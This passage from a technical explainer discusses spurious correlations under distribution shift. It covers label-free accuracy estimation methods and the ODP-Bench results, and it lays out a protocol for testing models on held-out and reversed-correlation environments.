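These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't identify the spurious features. Wrong labels could produce a similar pattern, because a better model would disagree with them more often. Mislabeling is a serious concern for the small subset of PACS, but less so for most of a large X-ray collection. The X-ray subset differed from the full test set in the shares of patients by sex, by race and with certain lung conditions. Attempts to describe the image subsets with language models gave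 inconsistent results.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also set a low threshold for calling a dataset "on the line". They use a correlation above 0.3, which can leave 91% of the variation unexplained. The strongest linear fits in Miller and colleagues' work left less than 2% unexplained.

### Whether benign shifts are the right test

The best argument for the existing benchmarks is that their shifts may be the ones most users face. WILDS uses real data from different hospitals, cameras and years. If a correlation helps in most of these environments, discarding it to guard against a rare case makes most predictions worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this view, that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds in aggregate.

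The two-feature example supports this defense for average error, because the ERM fit beats S on average if a doesn't vary too widely around 1. A benchmark that contains only reversals would measure how much damage a reversal does, but not how often reversals happen.

The defense is weaker when the new use removes the correlation. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to recognize collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube can score well on new X-rays from many hospitals. But doctors most need the model for undiagnosed patients, who don't have the tube yet.

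Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that a correlation can persist across real environments and still harm some people. If an occupation is mostly male in every country, a model that relies on gender may have high average accuracy everywhere but make more mistakes about women in that occupation. Natural benchmarks are therefore a reasonable guide to average performance across similar places. But an analyst who cares about particular groups, or whose users will see cases unlike those in the records, needs a test with the correlation removed or reversed.

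### Estimating accuracy without labels

An analyst often has features from the new environment before any outcomes. Several methods use these to estimate how well a model will do there:

- **Average thresholded confidence (ATC)** finds a confidence threshold from validation data and predicts that accuracy will equal the share of new cases above it. If a model is right on 80% of validation cases, the analyst sets the threshold so that 80% of those cases exceed it. If only 65% of the new cases exceed it, the predicted accuracy is 65%.
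- **Neighborhood invariance** measures how often the model's answer stays the same when the analyst slightly alters the input.
- **Agreement** measures how often pairs of models give the same answer. When accuracies lie on a line, agreement rates usually lie on nearly the same line, which the analyst can fit without labels from the new environment.
- **COTT** compares the labels the model predicts in the new environment with the true labels in the validation data, and treats large differences as likely errors.

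In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. They measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7. The table shows the four methods with the best overall results.

| Test data | ATC | Neighborhood invariance | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods out of ten |
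|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with added corruption | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++, new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| iWildCam, new camera locations | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
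| CheXpert, ill women | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

The methods worked well on synthetic corruptions, which most earlier studies had used, and poorly where spurious correlations were strong. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models are overconfident on groups where the correlation doesn't hold. For example, a network that has learned to associate blond hair with women may predict with high confidence that a blond man isn't blond.

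The test design probably explains COTT's large negative values. Each of the last three test sets contains only one true label. A perfect model would predict "waterbird" for every image in the set of waterbirds on land. Those predictions would differ sharply from the mixed labels in the validation data, so COTT would give the model a poor score. But this doesn't explain the failures of ATC and neighborhood invariance, because those methods had rank correlations of 0.74 or more on single categories of PACS, where no strong spurious correlation separated the groups.

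The last three rows are also based on 30 models each, so small differences between methods mean little. A rank correlation measures only how well a method orders the models, so a method could order them perfectly without showing whether the best one is accurate enough to use.

No label-free method can be reliable without further assumptions. In the two-feature example, the same unlabelled records can come from a hospital where the ERM fit has an error of 3.5 or from one where its error is 0.5, and a label-free method must give the same estimate for both. Such methods are therefore most useful as a warning to collect labels when the score is poor. A good score isn't enough to trust the model if the analyst suspects a spurious correlation.

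### A test protocol

The analyst should fix the selection rule and the largest acceptable error before training. The final test should use whole environments that were not used to train the model, choose its features or select its settings. With ten hospitals, for example, the analyst could train on six, choosing the settings by leaving out one of the six at a time, and keep the other four for the final test. Holding out a random sample of patients from all ten would measure performance only at hospitals represented in the training data.

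The held-out environments should differ from the training ones in the ways that matter for the intended use. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark's distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift. In a diversity shift, the test cases have feature values that the training data lack, such as much higher patient ages. In a correlation shift, a spurious relation weakens or reverses. An analyst should look for at least one environment of each kind, for example a hospital for elderly patients and one with a different policy on follow-up. Data from a later year can also reveal changes that a comparison of hospitals in the same year would miss.

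If no environment reverses a suspected correlation, the analyst can create the reversal. In the two-feature example, changing the sign of V in held-out records from a hospital with a = 1 gives exactly the distribution of a hospital with a = −1, because −V = −Y − η, and −η has the same distribution as η. The analyst can therefore find the error of 3.5 without data from such a hospital.

Resampling can do the same for a suspected cue that is either present or absent. Suppose the background matches the label in 9,000 of 10,000 test images. Keeping all 1,000 mismatched images and a random 111 of the others gives a test set where the background matches in only 10% of images. The sampling should keep the share of each label the same. If the background matched in 99% of the original images, the same procedure would leave only 111 images in total, and the standard error of the accuracy could be almost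 5 points. The analyst would then need to collect or edit images to get a useful test.

Adding more environments of the usual kind is no substitute for adding one in which the relation between color and label is reversed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports experiments on Colored MNIST with a fourth environment. The worst accuracy stayed far below the median when color had its usual relation to the label in that environment, but was much closer to the median when the relation was reversed.

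The report should give the error in every environment, the average error, and the largest error. It should also compare these results with those of an equally tuned ERM model and a constant prediction. Suppose the analyst trains at a = 1 and a = 2, then tests at four other hospitals.

| Test hospital | 0.4S + 0.4V | The same, with V reversed | S alone | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 0.96 | 2.24 | 1 | 2 |
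| a = 0.8 | 0.70 | 2.75 | 1 | 2 |
| a = 1.2 | 0.44 | 3.52 | 1 | 2 |
| a = 1.5 | 0.32 | 4.16 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 0.61 | 3.17 | 1 | 2 |
| Largest | 0.96 | 4.16 | 1 | 2 |

ERM beats S at all four hospitals and loses to it at all four after the reversal, when it does worse than the constant.

When a model fails, the analyst should also look for the reason. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes splitting the error into components, because a single score doesn't show why the model failed. One simple check is to refit the last layer on labelled cases from the failed environment. If the error falls sharply, the model had useful features but gave them the wrong weights. If it doesn't, the model may need different features or more varied training data.

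The uncertainty should reflect the number of environments as well as the number of cases. In the table, ERM's average advantage over S is 0.39. With only four hospitals, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.85, assuming the hospitals are a random sample and the differences are roughly normal. Training each method several times also matters, because networks with the same training accuracy can perform very differently in a new environment, as they did on Camelyon17.

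A few environments provide even less evidence about rare failures. If none of four randomly chosen hospitals has a reversed correlation, up to 53% of all hospitals could still have one, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 randomly chosen hospitals without a reversal. Few analysts have data from that many, so most have to judge the risk of a reversal from what they know about how each feature arises.
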